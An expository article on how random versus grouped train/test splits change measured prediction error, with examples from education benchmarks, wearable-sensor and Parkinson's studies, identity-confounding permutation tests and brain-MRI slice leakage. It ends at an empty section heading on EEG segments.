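# How the Choice of Data Split Changes Measured Prediction Error

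## What a held-out test set measures

A predictor is a rule that guesses an unknown fact about a case, its label, from known facts, its features. The features might be a student's age and past marks, and the label might be next year's exam result. People who build a predictor from data usually build it on one part of the data, the training set, and then count its mistakes on the rest, the test set. How they divide the data can change the measured error a great deal, even when the data and the method of building the predictor stay the same.

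In *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, Ma and Zhang (2026) audited seven public datasets used to predict student performance. One holds records of 666 candidates for an Indian entrance exam, from three education boards. Ma and Zhang fitted a linear model, which predicts with a weighted sum of the features, to results on a scale from 0 to 3, leaving out the columns that name the board. They trained on a random 80% of the candidates and tested on the other 20%. Over 100 such splits, the average R², a score with a maximum of 1, was 0.438. When they instead trained on candidates from two boards and tested on those from the third, taking each board in turn, the average R² fell to −0.060.

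A random split assigns each record to training or test by chance. A grouped split first groups records that share an origin, such as the same person, hospital or exam board, then assigns each whole group to either training or test.

R² compares a predictor with a crude rival that gives every test case the average label:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances of the labels from their average)

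A perfect predictor scores 1, one that does only as well as always guessing the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. The linear model therefore did slightly worse on the unseen boards than a constant guess.

R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the labels, so it falls if the labels in one group happen to lie close together, even when the predictor's errors are no larger. A mean squared error of 0.6 gives an R² of 0.4 where the labels have a variance of 1, and −0.2 where the variance is 0.5. Ma and Zhang also reported classification accuracy, which is not divided by the label variance. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, put 51.2% of candidates in the correct one of four classes under the random split and 39.0% under the grouped split. Always guessing the most common class would be right about 30% of the time.

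Differences between the boards may not account for all of the loss. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an R² of 0.322 on unseen boards, compared with 0.372 under the random split. Ma and Zhang therefore suspect that the linear model overfitted, or fitted chance patterns in its training data. The training sets also differed in size. A random split leaves about 533 candidates for training, but holding out the largest board, which has 396, leaves only 270.

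### Why a random test set gives an unbiased estimate

The case for the random split is a short piece of probability. Let f be a predictor whose training is finished, and let the loss L be the penalty for one prediction, for instance 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. Write P for the probability distribution from which cases come. The expected error of f is its average loss over the cases that P produces:

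R(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))], with features X and label Y drawn together from P

We can't compute R(f) exactly because we don't know P, but we can estimate it with the average loss on n test records drawn from P that played no part in training. The expected loss on each record is R(f), so the expected value of the average is also R(f). This makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that it will differ from R(f) in any single study but is not systematically too high or too low.

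A random split supplies such test records if the data are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every record is drawn from the same P and, given P, knowing some records tells you nothing about the others. *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (Stone, 1974) describes a cautious statistician who sets aside a random part of the sample, confident that it "will deliver an unbiased judgment".

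A single small test set gives a noisy estimate. Cross-validation uses every record for testing once. It divides the data into parts, often five or ten, tests on each part after training on all the others, and averages the results. Each round trains on a little less data than the final predictor will have, so the estimated error tends to be slightly too high. Otherwise, cross-validation rests on the same assumptions as a single split.

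Held-out testing began with psychologists and educators who wanted to select people for jobs and schools. In 1931, Larson split a sample at random to see how much worse a regression would fit new cases. In 1951, Charles Mosier insisted on "a separate, independent sample". According to *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019), he was also the first to use two halves of a sample in turn. Mosier used "cross-validation" only for a test on a second sample from the same population, and called a test in a different population "validity generalization".

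A test set can also measure balanced accuracy and AUC. Error rates are misleading when one class is rare. If 5% of patients are ill, a predictor that calls everyone healthy is right 95% of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative cases, is 50% for that predictor, which is the chance level for two classes. AUC applies to predictors that return a score instead of a yes or no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

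### Two assumptions that fail in practice

The argument for the random split holds only if records are independent and future cases come from the same population as the dataset. Real datasets often violate both conditions.

The test records must be independent of the training records for the expected loss on them to equal R(f). They must also be independent of one another for the average loss to be as precise as the count n suggests. Grouped records, such as repeated blood samples from the same patient, violate both conditions. If ten of a patient's twelve samples are in the training set, the other two are draws from that patient's distribution rather than fresh draws from the population of patients. A predictor with many features may then recognise the patient without having learned anything about the disease.

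Leakage occurs when a predictor receives information in training or testing that it would not have in real use. Whether having the same patient in both the training and test sets counts as leakage depends on that use, a point central to the tutorial *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026). A predictor meant for patients already on file will also have their earlier samples in real use, so a random split can be the right test.

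No split of a single dataset can show whether the dataset represents the population. *Fooling Yourself with Cross-Validation* (1983) demonstrated this with a small simulation. Results from unrepresentative samples held up well on test cases from the same sample, even though they were known to be false for the population.

Repeating the random split does not help either, because a validation estimate can be stable "and still target the wrong task", as Baygin and colleagues put it. On the entrance-exam data, the linear model beat the constant guess in all 100 random splits. Ma and Zhang also shuffled the labels on 30 of the splits and refitted the model, and the real labels gave a significantly better score each time. These checks show that the features carry some signal about candidates from the three boards in the data, but they do not test how well the model would predict for candidates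 from a fourth board.

### Three errors and the gap between them

Suppose that groups come from a population of groups, and that each group has its own distribution of records. One predictor then has three different expected errors:

- Seen-group error is the expected error on new records from groups that are in the training data.
- New-group error is the expected error on groups that are absent from the training data but come from the same population of groups.
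- New-population error is the expected error on groups from a population that differs systematically from the training population.

When each group has many records, a random split estimates the seen-group error, because the training set contains records from the same group as nearly every test record. A grouped split estimates the new-group error. Estimating the new-population error requires data from another population. Clinical researchers call this last kind of test external validation. *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* (Wilimitis and Walsh, 2023) describes it as the gold standard that developers have typically lacked.

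The distance from the first error to the last divides into two parts:

new-population − seen-group = (new-group − seen-group) + (new-population − new-group)

Suppose a pass/fail predictor is wrong about 5% of new candidates from the boards in its training data, 20% of candidates from other boards in the same country, and 35% of candidates from boards abroad. The total gap is 30 points, of which 15 come from the change of board (20 − 5) and 15 from the move abroad (35 − 20). A team that uses a random split will publish an error of 5%. It could correct that figure to 20% by splitting the same data by board, but it could not measure the remaining 15 points without foreign candidates to test on. Either part of the gap can be negative. The second part would be negative if foreign results were easier to predict than results from other boards in the same country.

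The error that matters depends on where the predictor will be used. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reached a similar view in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, which draws on 257 papers on evaluation, most of them about language processing. They concluded that random splits can give optimistic estimates, but that no one kind of split is right for every purpose.

Six of the seven education datasets record each case's group, so Ma and Zhang could compare the two splits on those six. The scores below are average R².

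| Dataset | Groups held out in turn | Linear, random split | Linear, grouped split | Forest, random split | Forest, grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open University results | 22 course cohorts | 0.471 | 0.410 | 0.577 | 0.482 |
| University dropout | 16 degree courses | 0.651 | 0.527 | 0.684 | 0.531 |
| Engagement on an online platform | 12 topics | 0.614 | 0.484 | 0.682 | 0.594 |
| Entrance exam | 3 education boards | 0.438 | −0.060 | 0.372 | 0.322 |
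| Secondary-school grades | 2 schools | 0.242 | −0.097 | 0.285 | 0.018 |
| University course grades | 4 courses | 0.041 | −8.79 | 0.521 | −13.0 |

R² fell by between 0.06 and 0.15 in the three datasets with a dozen or more groups, so the random split overstated it only mildly. Part of the reason may be that these datasets' features, such as earlier assessment scores, are closely related to the outcome. At the other extreme, a dataset of only 145 students had an R² of −8.79, which means that its squared errors averaged nearly ten times the variance of grades within the held-out course.

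The forest's 0.521 on the same 145 students is also questionable, because the paper's supplement gives a second random-split figure for it, 0.085. Ma and Zhang do not explain the difference. The higher figure seems to come from a run that included the course number as a feature, and the lower one from a run that left it out. If so, most of the forest's apparent skill came from information about which course a student had taken.

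Grouped splits can also mislead. In an earlier analysis, the linear model scored −2.03 on held-out topics from the online platform because its inputs included columns naming the topic. The column for the held-out topic never varied in training, so the model could not learn a weight for it from the data. Without those columns, the score was 0.484.

A grouped split also gives little information about new groups when the data contain only two or three. With two schools, training on one and testing on the other compares only those two schools. Ma and Zhang treat such results as stress tests, and Baygin and colleagues take the same view of studies with three medical centres. The fall on the entrance exam is hard to place in the decomposition because three boards are too few to show whether they differ as any boards would or belong to systematically different populations.

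### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data on which the predictor is tested or used. The joint distribution of features X and labels Y can be factored as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y), and shifts are usually classified by which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, the mix of features changes but the probability of each label given the features stays the same. For example, an evening school full of adults might use an exam predictor trained mostly on teenagers, with age and past marks still related to success exactly as before. The error rises if the predictor was already poor on adults because the training data had too few of them to influence it.

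Under label shift, the frequency of each label changes, but the cases within each label look the same. Flu produces the same symptoms in an epidemic as in a quiet month, but far more patients have it during the epidemic. If a predictor correctly identifies 90% of patients with flu and 90% of patients without it, its flu diagnoses are right 90% of the time when half the patients have flu, but only 50% of the time when a tenth do.

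The relation between features and label can also change. If an exam board raises its pass mark, some sets of answers that used to pass will now fail. The analyst cannot learn the new rule from old records, even by reweighting them, and so needs new labels.

These kinds of shift usually occur together, but the choice of score can help distinguish them. AUC and balanced accuracy depend only on the predictor's outputs within each class. Pure label shift therefore leaves both unchanged, apart from sampling noise, if the predictor's threshold is fixed. If a predictor's AUC is lower at a second hospital, a different proportion of sick patients cannot fully explain the drop.

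### How many independent cases a test set holds

Even when a split is correctly grouped by person, the test records are not independent of one another, because records from the same person tend to be similar. Suppose 20 people contribute 100 voice recordings each, and cross-validation grouped by person gives an accuracy of 80%. If the 2,000 records were independent, the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000), or 0.9 percentage points.

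But a predictor that gets one recording of a person right is more likely to get that person's other recordings right. Call the correlation between two such outcomes ρ, and let m be the number of records per person. The sum of one person's m outcomes has a variance made up of m individual variances, each σ², and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρσ². That comes to mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ], where independent records would give only mσ². The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of records by it gives the effective sample size:

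effective sample size = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With m = 100 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. The 2,000 recordings therefore carry about as much information as 65 independent ones, and the standard error is √(0.16 / 65), or about 5 percentage points. A 95% interval around the 80% accuracy runs from roughly 70% to 90%, compared with 78% to 82% under the naive calculation.

Increasing the recordings per person from 100 to 1,000 would raise the effective sample only from 65 to about 67, while adding ten people with 100 recordings each would raise it to 98. A single grouped split is much less precise than cross-validation here. With four of the 20 people in the test set, the effective sample is 13 and the standard error is 11 points. These figures depend on ρ, which analysts seldom know well, and the formula assumes groups of roughly equal size. Baygin and colleagues therefore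 advise treating the number of groups as the main measure of sample size.

Many studies have few cases even before this correction. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, found a median of 89 samples across 642 brain-imaging studies. With 100 fully independent test cases and a true accuracy of 75%, chance alone shifts the measured accuracy by up to about 7 points either way in 90% of test sets. On real brain-imaging data, where samples are correlated, that margin was at least 10 points. The scatter of scores across cross-validation rounds is a poor estimate of this uncertainty, because the rounds share most of their training data. In Varoquaux's simulations, error bars based on that scatter were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

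## Wearable sensors: records from the same person in training and test data

Phones and wearable sensors yield many records from few people. Researchers usually cut a motion signal into windows of a few seconds and compute features for each window, so 30 volunteers can supply ten thousand records. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, tested how much the choice of split changes the measured error on such data.

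Saeb and colleagues used a public dataset in which 30 people carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying down, walking, and going up and down stairs. It has 10,299 records, about 343 per person. Each record has 561 features computed from 2.56 seconds of readings from the phone's accelerometer and gyroscope, which sense movement and rotation. They trained random forests to predict the activity from these features, using 2, 10 or 30 of the people and cross-validation with 2, 10 or 30 parts. They repeated the procedure 100 times, drawing new people and parts each time.

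Under a random split, the forests misclassified about 2% of records with only two people in the data, and adding people or parts changed that figure little. Under a split by person, which clinical papers call "subject-wise", the error was 27% when a forest was trained on one person and tested on another. It fell to 9% with 30 people divided into two halves, and levelled off at about 7% with 30 parts, when each forest was trained on 29 people. Recruiting more volunteers made the predictor much more accurate for new users, but a team that used only the random split would have seen little reason to recruit them.

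Everyone performed all six activities, so recognising the person did not reveal the label. The forests predicted better because their training data included examples of the same person walking or climbing stairs. Having the same person in training and test data is a bigger problem for diagnosis, since all of a person's records usually carry the same label. If a model can use the features to match a test record to a person in the training data, it can also infer the diagnosis.

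### Recognising a person instead of a disease

Saeb and colleagues illustrate this with four imaginary people and one feature, walking speed. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second. The other two have Parkinson's disease, which slows movement, and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person contributes ten records, and their speeds never vary.

Under a split by person, a rule with a single speed cut-off classifies the fastest and slowest people correctly and the two in the middle incorrectly, so its accuracy is about 50%. When the slow healthy person is in the test set, the cut-off fitted to the other three is about 0.8 metres per second, and the rule classifies that person as ill. When the faster patient is in the test set, the cut-off is about 0.3, and the rule classifies that patient as healthy. Under a random split, the training set contains most of each person's records. Nobody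 else walks at 0.4 metres per second, so any record with that speed must come from the slow healthy person, and accuracy can reach 100%.

Only a flexible predictor can benefit from this. Healthy and ill people alternate along the speed scale, so a single cut-off classifies at most three of the four correctly under any split. A rule that copies the label of the nearest training record scores 100% under the random split, but it gets all four people wrong under the split by person, because the person closest in speed always has the opposite diagnosis.

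To find out when the two splits diverge, Saeb and colleagues simulated patients and healthy people with this model:

yₛᵣₙ = a·βₛ + b·uₛₙ + c·vₛᵣₙ + d·εₙ

Here y is the value of feature n in record r of person s. The disease term β is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, and a sets its strength. A person's constant offset on that feature is u, v is noise that changes from record to record, and ε is an offset that everyone shares. All three are draws from a standard normal distribution, scaled by b, c and d.

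They set a to 0.5 and d to 0.1, and varied b and c between 0 and 2. Each sample had 4 to 32 people, half of them ill, with 10 features and 100 records per person. They trained random forests on half of the data and tested them on the other half. They also tested each forest on ten newly simulated people to measure the true error for new patients.

The error measured with the split by person followed the true error closely as the number of people changed, while the error measured with the random split fell far below it. In small samples, larger differences between people (a higher b) sharply raised the error under the split by person but not under the random split, because the random split's training set already contained records from nearly everyone. The gap between the two measured errors did not close, but it narrowed as the sample grew because one person is harder to pick out among 32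 than among 4.

### Why many features make people recognisable

We can use the same model to see why the number of features matters. When a = 0, the features contain no information about the disease. The squared distance between two records is the sum of the squared differences over all N features.

The shared offset d·ε cancels in every difference. If both records come from the same person, b·u cancels too. Only c(v − v′) remains, with variance 2c², so the squared distance averages 2c²N. If the records come from different people, each difference is b(u − u′) + c(v − v′), with variance 2(b² + c²), and the squared distance averages 2(b² + c²)N.

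The gap between these averages, 2b²N, grows in proportion to N, while the spread around each average grows only with the square root of N. When each difference has variance σ², the squared distance has a standard deviation of σ²√(2N). The figures below are for b = c = 1.

| Number of features | Same person: mean (s.d.) | Different people: mean (s.d.) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 (4) | 8 (8) |
| 100 | 200 (28) | 400 (57) |

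With 100 features, the gap of 200 is 3.5 times the larger standard deviation, so the training record nearest to a test record almost always comes from the same person and has the correct label. Under a random split, a predictor that copies the nearest record's label therefore has an error close to zero, even though the features contain no information about the disease. For a new person, the nearest record comes from someone else, whose diagnosis is unrelated, so the error is 50%.

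With two features, a given record from another person is closer to the test record than a given record from the same person about a third of the time. The predictor therefore often copies another person's label, and the random split understates its error by less.

Even weak differences between people can be detected with enough features. The gap divided by the larger standard deviation is b²√(N/2) / (b² + c²). If b is half of c, reaching the same ratio of 3.5 takes about 625 features instead of 100. This derivation assumes independent features, but the 561 features in the activity data all come from the same short signals and overlap a good deal, so they are equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

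### How common the random split was

Saeb and colleagues also reviewed studies published after 2010 that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes. They screened the first 200 of 369 search results and kept 62 papers that had several records per person and described their cross-validation clearly enough to classify. Of these, 28 (45%) used a random split and 34 split by person.

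They could extract an accuracy from 47 of the papers. The median error was 5.6% among those with a random split and 13.0% among those that split by person. These papers studied different conditions with different sensors, so this comparison, unlike the activity experiment, does not isolate the effect of the split. Other researchers do not seem to have discounted the lower errors from random splits, since the papers reporting them had a median of 9.0 citations, compared with 10.5 for the rest.

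### The dispute over splitting by person

Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux reviewed the paper before publication, and the journal published their views with a reply in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). Little accepted that predictors can rely on a person's identity but denied that splitting the data by person solves the problem.

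He described the data with a mixture model, in which each record comes from one of several people and each person has their own distribution of features. Records are independent of each other given the person. All the records are then independent draws from the same mixture, as a random split requires. Removing one person from the training data removes their part of the mixture, so the training and test distributions no longer match.

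To support this, Little used voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. On the feature he examined, each person's values differed significantly from those of everyone else combined, but successive recordings of the same person were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.06. He argued that a predictor may then fail on a person left out of the training data because it could not learn a necessary part of the pattern, which he called underfitting. If so, the gap between the two splits could arise because splitting by person overestimates the error.

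He also pointed out that splitting by person doesn't remove some confounds. If all the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, a predictor can detect age instead of disease, and it will do so equally well for new volunteers recruited in the same way. Researchers might then trust the result merely because they used the prescribed split.

Varoquaux answered that the right split depends on the intended use. He wrote the label as y = f(X, Z) + e, where X is the features, Z identifies the person they came from and e is noise. For diagnosis of new patients, the expected error must average over people as well as records, so all of a person's records must be in either the training set or the test set. For prognosis in a known patient, the expected error is conditional on that person, so their earlier records belong in the training set and their later ones in the test set. He agreed with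 Little that changing the split can measure the effect of a confound but cannot remove it.

Saeb and colleagues replied that a random split of a small sample would let one "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. They argued that if a study recruits at random from the target population, a volunteer whose records are absent from the training data is equivalent to a future patient. They conceded that developers who try many settings on the same test people can still fit their choices to those people, and recommended isolating the test data from the start or running a preregistered replication.

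Much of the disagreement is about which error to estimate. Little's argument is valid if the next record will come from someone already in the dataset, in which case it justifies using the random split to estimate seen-group error. Saeb and colleagues wanted to estimate new-group error. Their simulation cannot show that this is the right target, because they had already chosen to measure the "true" error on new people.

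Little's correlation of 0.06 does not settle the question either, because it measures only whether a recording predicts the same person's next one once that person's average is known. In the model of Saeb and colleagues, this correlation is zero because a person's records differ only by independent noise. Across the whole population, however, two records from the same person have a correlation of b² / (b² + c²), which is 0.5 when b = c. This second correlation makes people recognisable, and it can take any value even when the first is near zero.

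Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, simulated Little's mixture model with 20 people and ten features that carried no information about the disease. A random forest had an AUC of 0.89 under a random split and 0.43 under a split by person. The correct value for new people is 0.5, and 0.43 is within the range that chance produces with so few people. The 0.89 is a fair estimate for further records from the same 20 people, but seen-group error has little practical use when the label never changes, because the training data already contain each person's diagnosis.

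Splitting by person is still valid, even though underfitting is a real effect. A forest trained on one person misclassifies 27% of another person's activities. The split overestimates error only as much as cross-validation usually does by training on less data. In the activity data, this is the difference between 9% error with half the people in training and 7% with nearly all of them.

Several other uses call for other splits:

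| Intended use | Suitable test data |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing people never recorded before | People absent from training |
| Predicting the future state of a known patient | The patient's later records, after training on earlier ones |
| A device that each new user calibrates with a few labelled records | New people, with their first few records moved into training |
| Labelling scattered gaps in recordings of people already in the data | Records chosen at random |
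| Diagnosing patients at another clinic | All records from a clinic absent from training |

A random split is unsuitable for prognosis, even though the same patient must appear in both the training and test data. Saeb and colleagues noted that it would put some of the patient's later records in the training data, so the predictor would use them to predict earlier ones.

### A test for identity confounding

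Chaibub Neto and colleagues call the problem identity confounding: the classifier links features to diagnoses by way of who the person is. They devised a permutation test, which compares the real result with results on deliberately shuffled data, to measure how much of a random-split score comes from recognising people. It works as follows:

1. Split the records at random, train the classifier and note its AUC on the test records.
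2. Shuffle the diagnoses among people, so that all of a person's records receive the same new label.
3. Train and test again with the new labels, keeping the same records in training and test.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times or more.

The shuffled labels have no systematic relation to the disease, but each person still has the same label in the training and test data. A classifier can therefore beat chance only by using features that distinguish people. If the median AUC over the shuffles is well above 0.5, identity confounding is present. The share of shuffles with an AUC at least as high as that for the real labels is a p-value for disease recognition. A small share means the classifier has learned something about the disease in addition to recognising people.

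An ordinary permutation test, which shuffles the labels record by record, would give a different answer because it breaks the link between features and people as well as the link between features and disease. The shuffled AUCs would cluster around 0.5, so the AUC of a classifier that only recognised people would look highly significant.

A median slightly above 0.5 can occur even when cases and controls differ only through the disease. In one simulation of this situation, the median was 0.55. This happens because a random reshuffle usually leaves the new labels partly aligned with the real ones or partly opposed to them, and a classifier can use either pattern.

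The team applied the test to mPower, a study in which people with and without Parkinson's disease performed short tasks on their iPhones. They chose 11 male patients and 11 healthy men of the same ages, each with at least 100 records. A random forest using 13 voice features reached an AUC of 0.952 under a random split, which would usually be considered excellent for a diagnostic test. The median AUC with shuffled diagnoses was 0.954, and the p-value for disease recognition was 0.58, so there was no evidence that the forest had learned to recognize Parkinson's disease. There was no such evidence under a split by person either (p = 0.72).

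Thirteen features were enough because the recordings differed so much between people. Some of those differences may have been unrelated to the voice. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest that background noise and the distance between mouth and microphone could also identify a volunteer who always records in the same room.

In a second task, tapping on the screen, the AUCs with shuffled labels were again far above 0.5, but the AUC with the real labels was higher still (p = 0.014). A split by person gave weaker evidence of a disease signal (p = 0.055), but that evidence became much stronger when the team raised the number of people from 22 to 290. The tapping classifier had therefore been underfitting, as Little suspected, and adding people largely fixed this. Underfitting cannot explain the voice result of 0.954, however, because that figure came from training and testing on a random split.

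With 240 people, the forest began to detect a disease signal in the voice data under the random split. It still detected none under the split by person, which put 120 people in the training set. The shuffled AUCs fell as the number of people grew but remained very high.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, found strong identity confounding in two more public Parkinson's voice datasets, with 32 and 40 people. This form of the test requires one label per person, so it does not apply to the activity data of Saeb and colleagues, where each person has six labels. It also detects only confounding by identity, not by other factors such as age. The controls in mPower were younger than the patients on average, so the team matched the men by age before running the test.

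A more direct check is to train a classifier to identify the person each record came from. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, classifiers using movement data under a random split identified every participant correctly. The researchers then used the permutation test to check whether the classifiers' apparent ability to detect autism also came from recognizing individual participants.

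### Which classifiers lose most

In *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data*, Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger compared ten kinds of classifier on 623 hops by 72 people who had had a knee ligament reconstructed. The classifiers used ten features of joint movement and force to predict whether the person feared another injury. Half of the participants did, according to their answers to one questionnaire item. The table shows the accuracy of five of the classifiers when the data were split randomly into ten parts and when each person in turn formed the test set.

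| Classifier | Random split | Split by person |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Extra trees, a relative of the random forest | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The flexible classifiers lost 20 to 25 points, and the two linear ones lost 6 or 7. (The paper's text gives the linear loss as at most 3 points, but its results table contradicts this.) The difference fits the walking-speed example. Nearest neighbours and tree-based methods can assign a label to each person's small region of feature space, while a linear classifier has to draw one boundary through everyone's data. A small loss therefore does not show that a dataset is free of identity information, since the classifier may be unable to use it.

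Even the lower figures may be somewhat too high. Karbalaie and colleagues chose the ten features from 624 candidates before cross-validation began. They argue that fixing the list in advance prevented any bias, but the ranking seems to have used the labels of all 72 people, including those later used for testing. If so, the choice of features gave the classifier some information about each test person.

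Accuracy also varied greatly from person to person. For extra trees, it averaged 0.67 across people, with a standard deviation of 0.34. With 72 people, the standard error of that average is 0.34/√72, or 0.04, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.59 to 0.75.

### What a split by person leaves untested

Some recent studies split by person from the start. Win and Bhidayasiri (2026), in *CheckPD App Smartphone Motor Time-Series Modeling for Parkinson Disease Case-Control Discrimination*, assigned 679 people to training or test before cutting their phone recordings into windows. Their best combination of tasks reached an AUC of 0.91 (95% interval 0.84 to 0.97) on 90 held-out people, so identity confounding cannot explain the score. But the controls were healthy, whereas a doctor often has to distinguish Parkinson's disease from other disorders that look like it. Win and Bhidayasiri call for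 tests of that distinction and for validation on outside data.

Distinguishing two similar disorders across several hospitals was much harder in Selzam, Häring and colleagues (2026), *Signal-based differentiation of essential and dystonic tremor*. Essential tremor is a regular shaking, mostly of the hands and arms. Dystonic tremor occurs in a body part that also has dystonia, a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions. The two need different treatments but are hard to tell apart. The team used accelerometer recordings from 37 patients with essential tremor and 27 with dystonic tremor, diagnosed by specialists in Graz, London and Seville. They computed 6,387 features per recording and kept all of a patient's recordings in the same fold of the cross-validation.

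Within single centres, the best combinations of features classified 90.2% of cases correctly in Graz, 78.3% in Seville and 71.7% in London. When the team pooled data from the three centres, the best accuracy was 69.0%. No feature consistently separated the two disorders at all three centres.

The 69.0% accuracy applies to new patients at the three hospitals studied, because the training data in the pooled analysis still included other patients from the test patient's own hospital. The team did not report results from training on two hospitals and testing on the third, and accuracy at an unfamiliar hospital could be lower still.

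Chance may account for part of the high score in Graz. The three centres averaged about 21 of these patients each. If 6,387 useless features each classified 20 patients no better than a coin flip, about 38 of them would be right for at least 16 patients, and on average one would be right for at least 18, an accuracy of 90%. Selzam and colleagues picked the best features by their accuracy on each centre's own patients, so those features probably scored well partly by chance. Keeping each patient's records entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data does not prevent this.

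Selzam and colleagues also suggest that specialists at the three centres diagnose differently. Standard measures such as tremor frequency differed between centres even among patients with the same diagnosis. If diagnostic practice does differ, the relation between features and labels changes from one hospital to the next, and a predictor trained in Graz partly learns how neurologists there use the two terms. When the team grouped the recordings without using the diagnoses, they found two clusters, one more regular than the other, but these matched the doctors' labels in only 59% of cases.

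The centres also used different equipment and recording protocols. Selzam and colleagues doubt that this caused the failure, because they had harmonised the signals with a procedure from an earlier multi-centre study, *Phenotypical Differentiation of Tremor Using Time Series Feature Extraction and Machine Learning*. In that study, similar features distinguished essential tremor from Parkinson's tremor better than older measures did. This makes equipment a less likely cause but doesn't rule it out. Differences in referral could also contribute, since none of the centres had a representative sample of patients. Having doctors from all three centres diagnose the same patients would help separate these explanations, but the team did not have video recordings of every patient.

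## Brain scans and brain recordings: pieces of one patient's data on both sides of the split

A wearable-sensor study collects many records from each volunteer, but a brain-imaging study often has only one scan or recording per person, which researchers cut into pieces to get more training examples. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) produces a three-dimensional grid of brightness values, for example 176 × 208 × 176. Many neural networks accept only two-dimensional images, so researchers feed them slices of the scan and label each slice with the patient's diagnosis. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers usually cut each recording of several minutes into segments of a few seconds.

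When the pieces are split at random, nearly every patient in the test data is also in the training data. Suppose each scan supplies eight slices and the split holds out a tenth of all slices. For each test slice, an average of 6.3 of the other seven slices from the same brain are in the training set. The chance that none of them are is about 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. As with the wearable sensors, a classifier can match the test slice to a brain it saw in training and copy that brain's label.

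### Slices of a brain scan

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured the effect on four collections of scans. From OASIS and ADNI, they used scans from 100 people with Alzheimer's disease and 100 healthy controls each. From PPMI, they used scans from 100 people recently diagnosed with Parkinson's disease and 100 controls. A private collection from Versilia, Italy, had scans from 17 people with Parkinson's and 17 controls. The team also drew ten random subsets of 34 people from OASIS to study small samples.

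From each scan, they kept the eight horizontal slices with the highest entropy, a measure of how varied the grey levels are. They then trained three convolutional neural networks to classify the slices: two versions of VGG16 and one ResNet-18, all pretrained on other images. The table gives the percentage of test slices classified correctly, averaged over the three networks, where guessing would score 50%.

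| Data | People | Split by person | Random split of slices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS, Alzheimer's | 200 | 67.0 | 96.7 | 29.7 |
| ADNI, Alzheimer's | 200 | 68.4 | 95.8 | 27.4 |
| OASIS subsets, Alzheimer's | 34 | 55.4 | 99.2 | 43.8 |
| PPMI, Parkinson's | 200 | 47.7 | 94.8 | 47.1 |
| Versilia, Parkinson's | 34 | 49.4 | 95.5 | 46.1 |
| OASIS, random labels | 200 | 51.1 | 94.8 | 43.7 |

The paper's abstract reports inflation of 29 to 55 points across the four collections. The 55-point figure is the gap for one network on the Versilia data. The gaps averaged over the networks range from 27 to 47 points.

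Under the random split, the four collections look about equally easy. The split by person shows that the networks learned something about Alzheimer's that carried over to new people, but nothing detectable about Parkinson's. The random split is also misleading about the effect of sample size. Cutting OASIS from 200 people to 34 lowered accuracy for new people from 67% to 55%, while random-split accuracy rose from 97% to 99%.

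Hon and Khan had already reported an accuracy of 96.25% on the same 200 OASIS scans, and their code split the data by slice. On those scans, the two VGG16 networks of Yagis and colleagues scored 94% and 97% with a random split and 66% with a split by person.

The true gap may be somewhat smaller than the one in the table. In most of the runs with real diagnoses, the networks classified their training slices almost perfectly, so they were overfitting. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that less overfitting might have raised the accuracy for new people. They cite a larger study by Wen and colleagues, with 666 people from ADNI, in which balanced accuracy was 79% when the data were split by person and up to 100% when they were split by slice.

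### Random labels as a control

The last row of the table comes from a control experiment. Yagis and colleagues randomly labeled each of the 200 people in OASIS "patient" or "healthy" and gave all eight of a person's slices the same label. The three networks still predicted the assigned label for 94% to 96% of test slices under the random split, and for 49% to 53% under the split by person.

The control is a single round of the permutation test that Chaibub Neto and colleagues repeated a thousand times. Because the labels are random, recognising the disease cannot help a model predict them. The only useful information about a test slice's label is the label on other slices of the same brain. A random split leaves those slices in the training set and a split by person removes them, so the 44-point gap between the two splits is due to leakage alone.

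One round is enough here because the effect is so large. With 200 people, the share of random labels that match the real diagnoses typically differs from 50% by only about 3.5 percentage points.

On the random split, accuracy was only about two points higher with real diagnoses than with meaningless ones (96.7% against 94.8%). An accuracy of 95% from such a split is therefore almost no evidence that the scans contain a sign of the disease.

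### Segments of a brain recording

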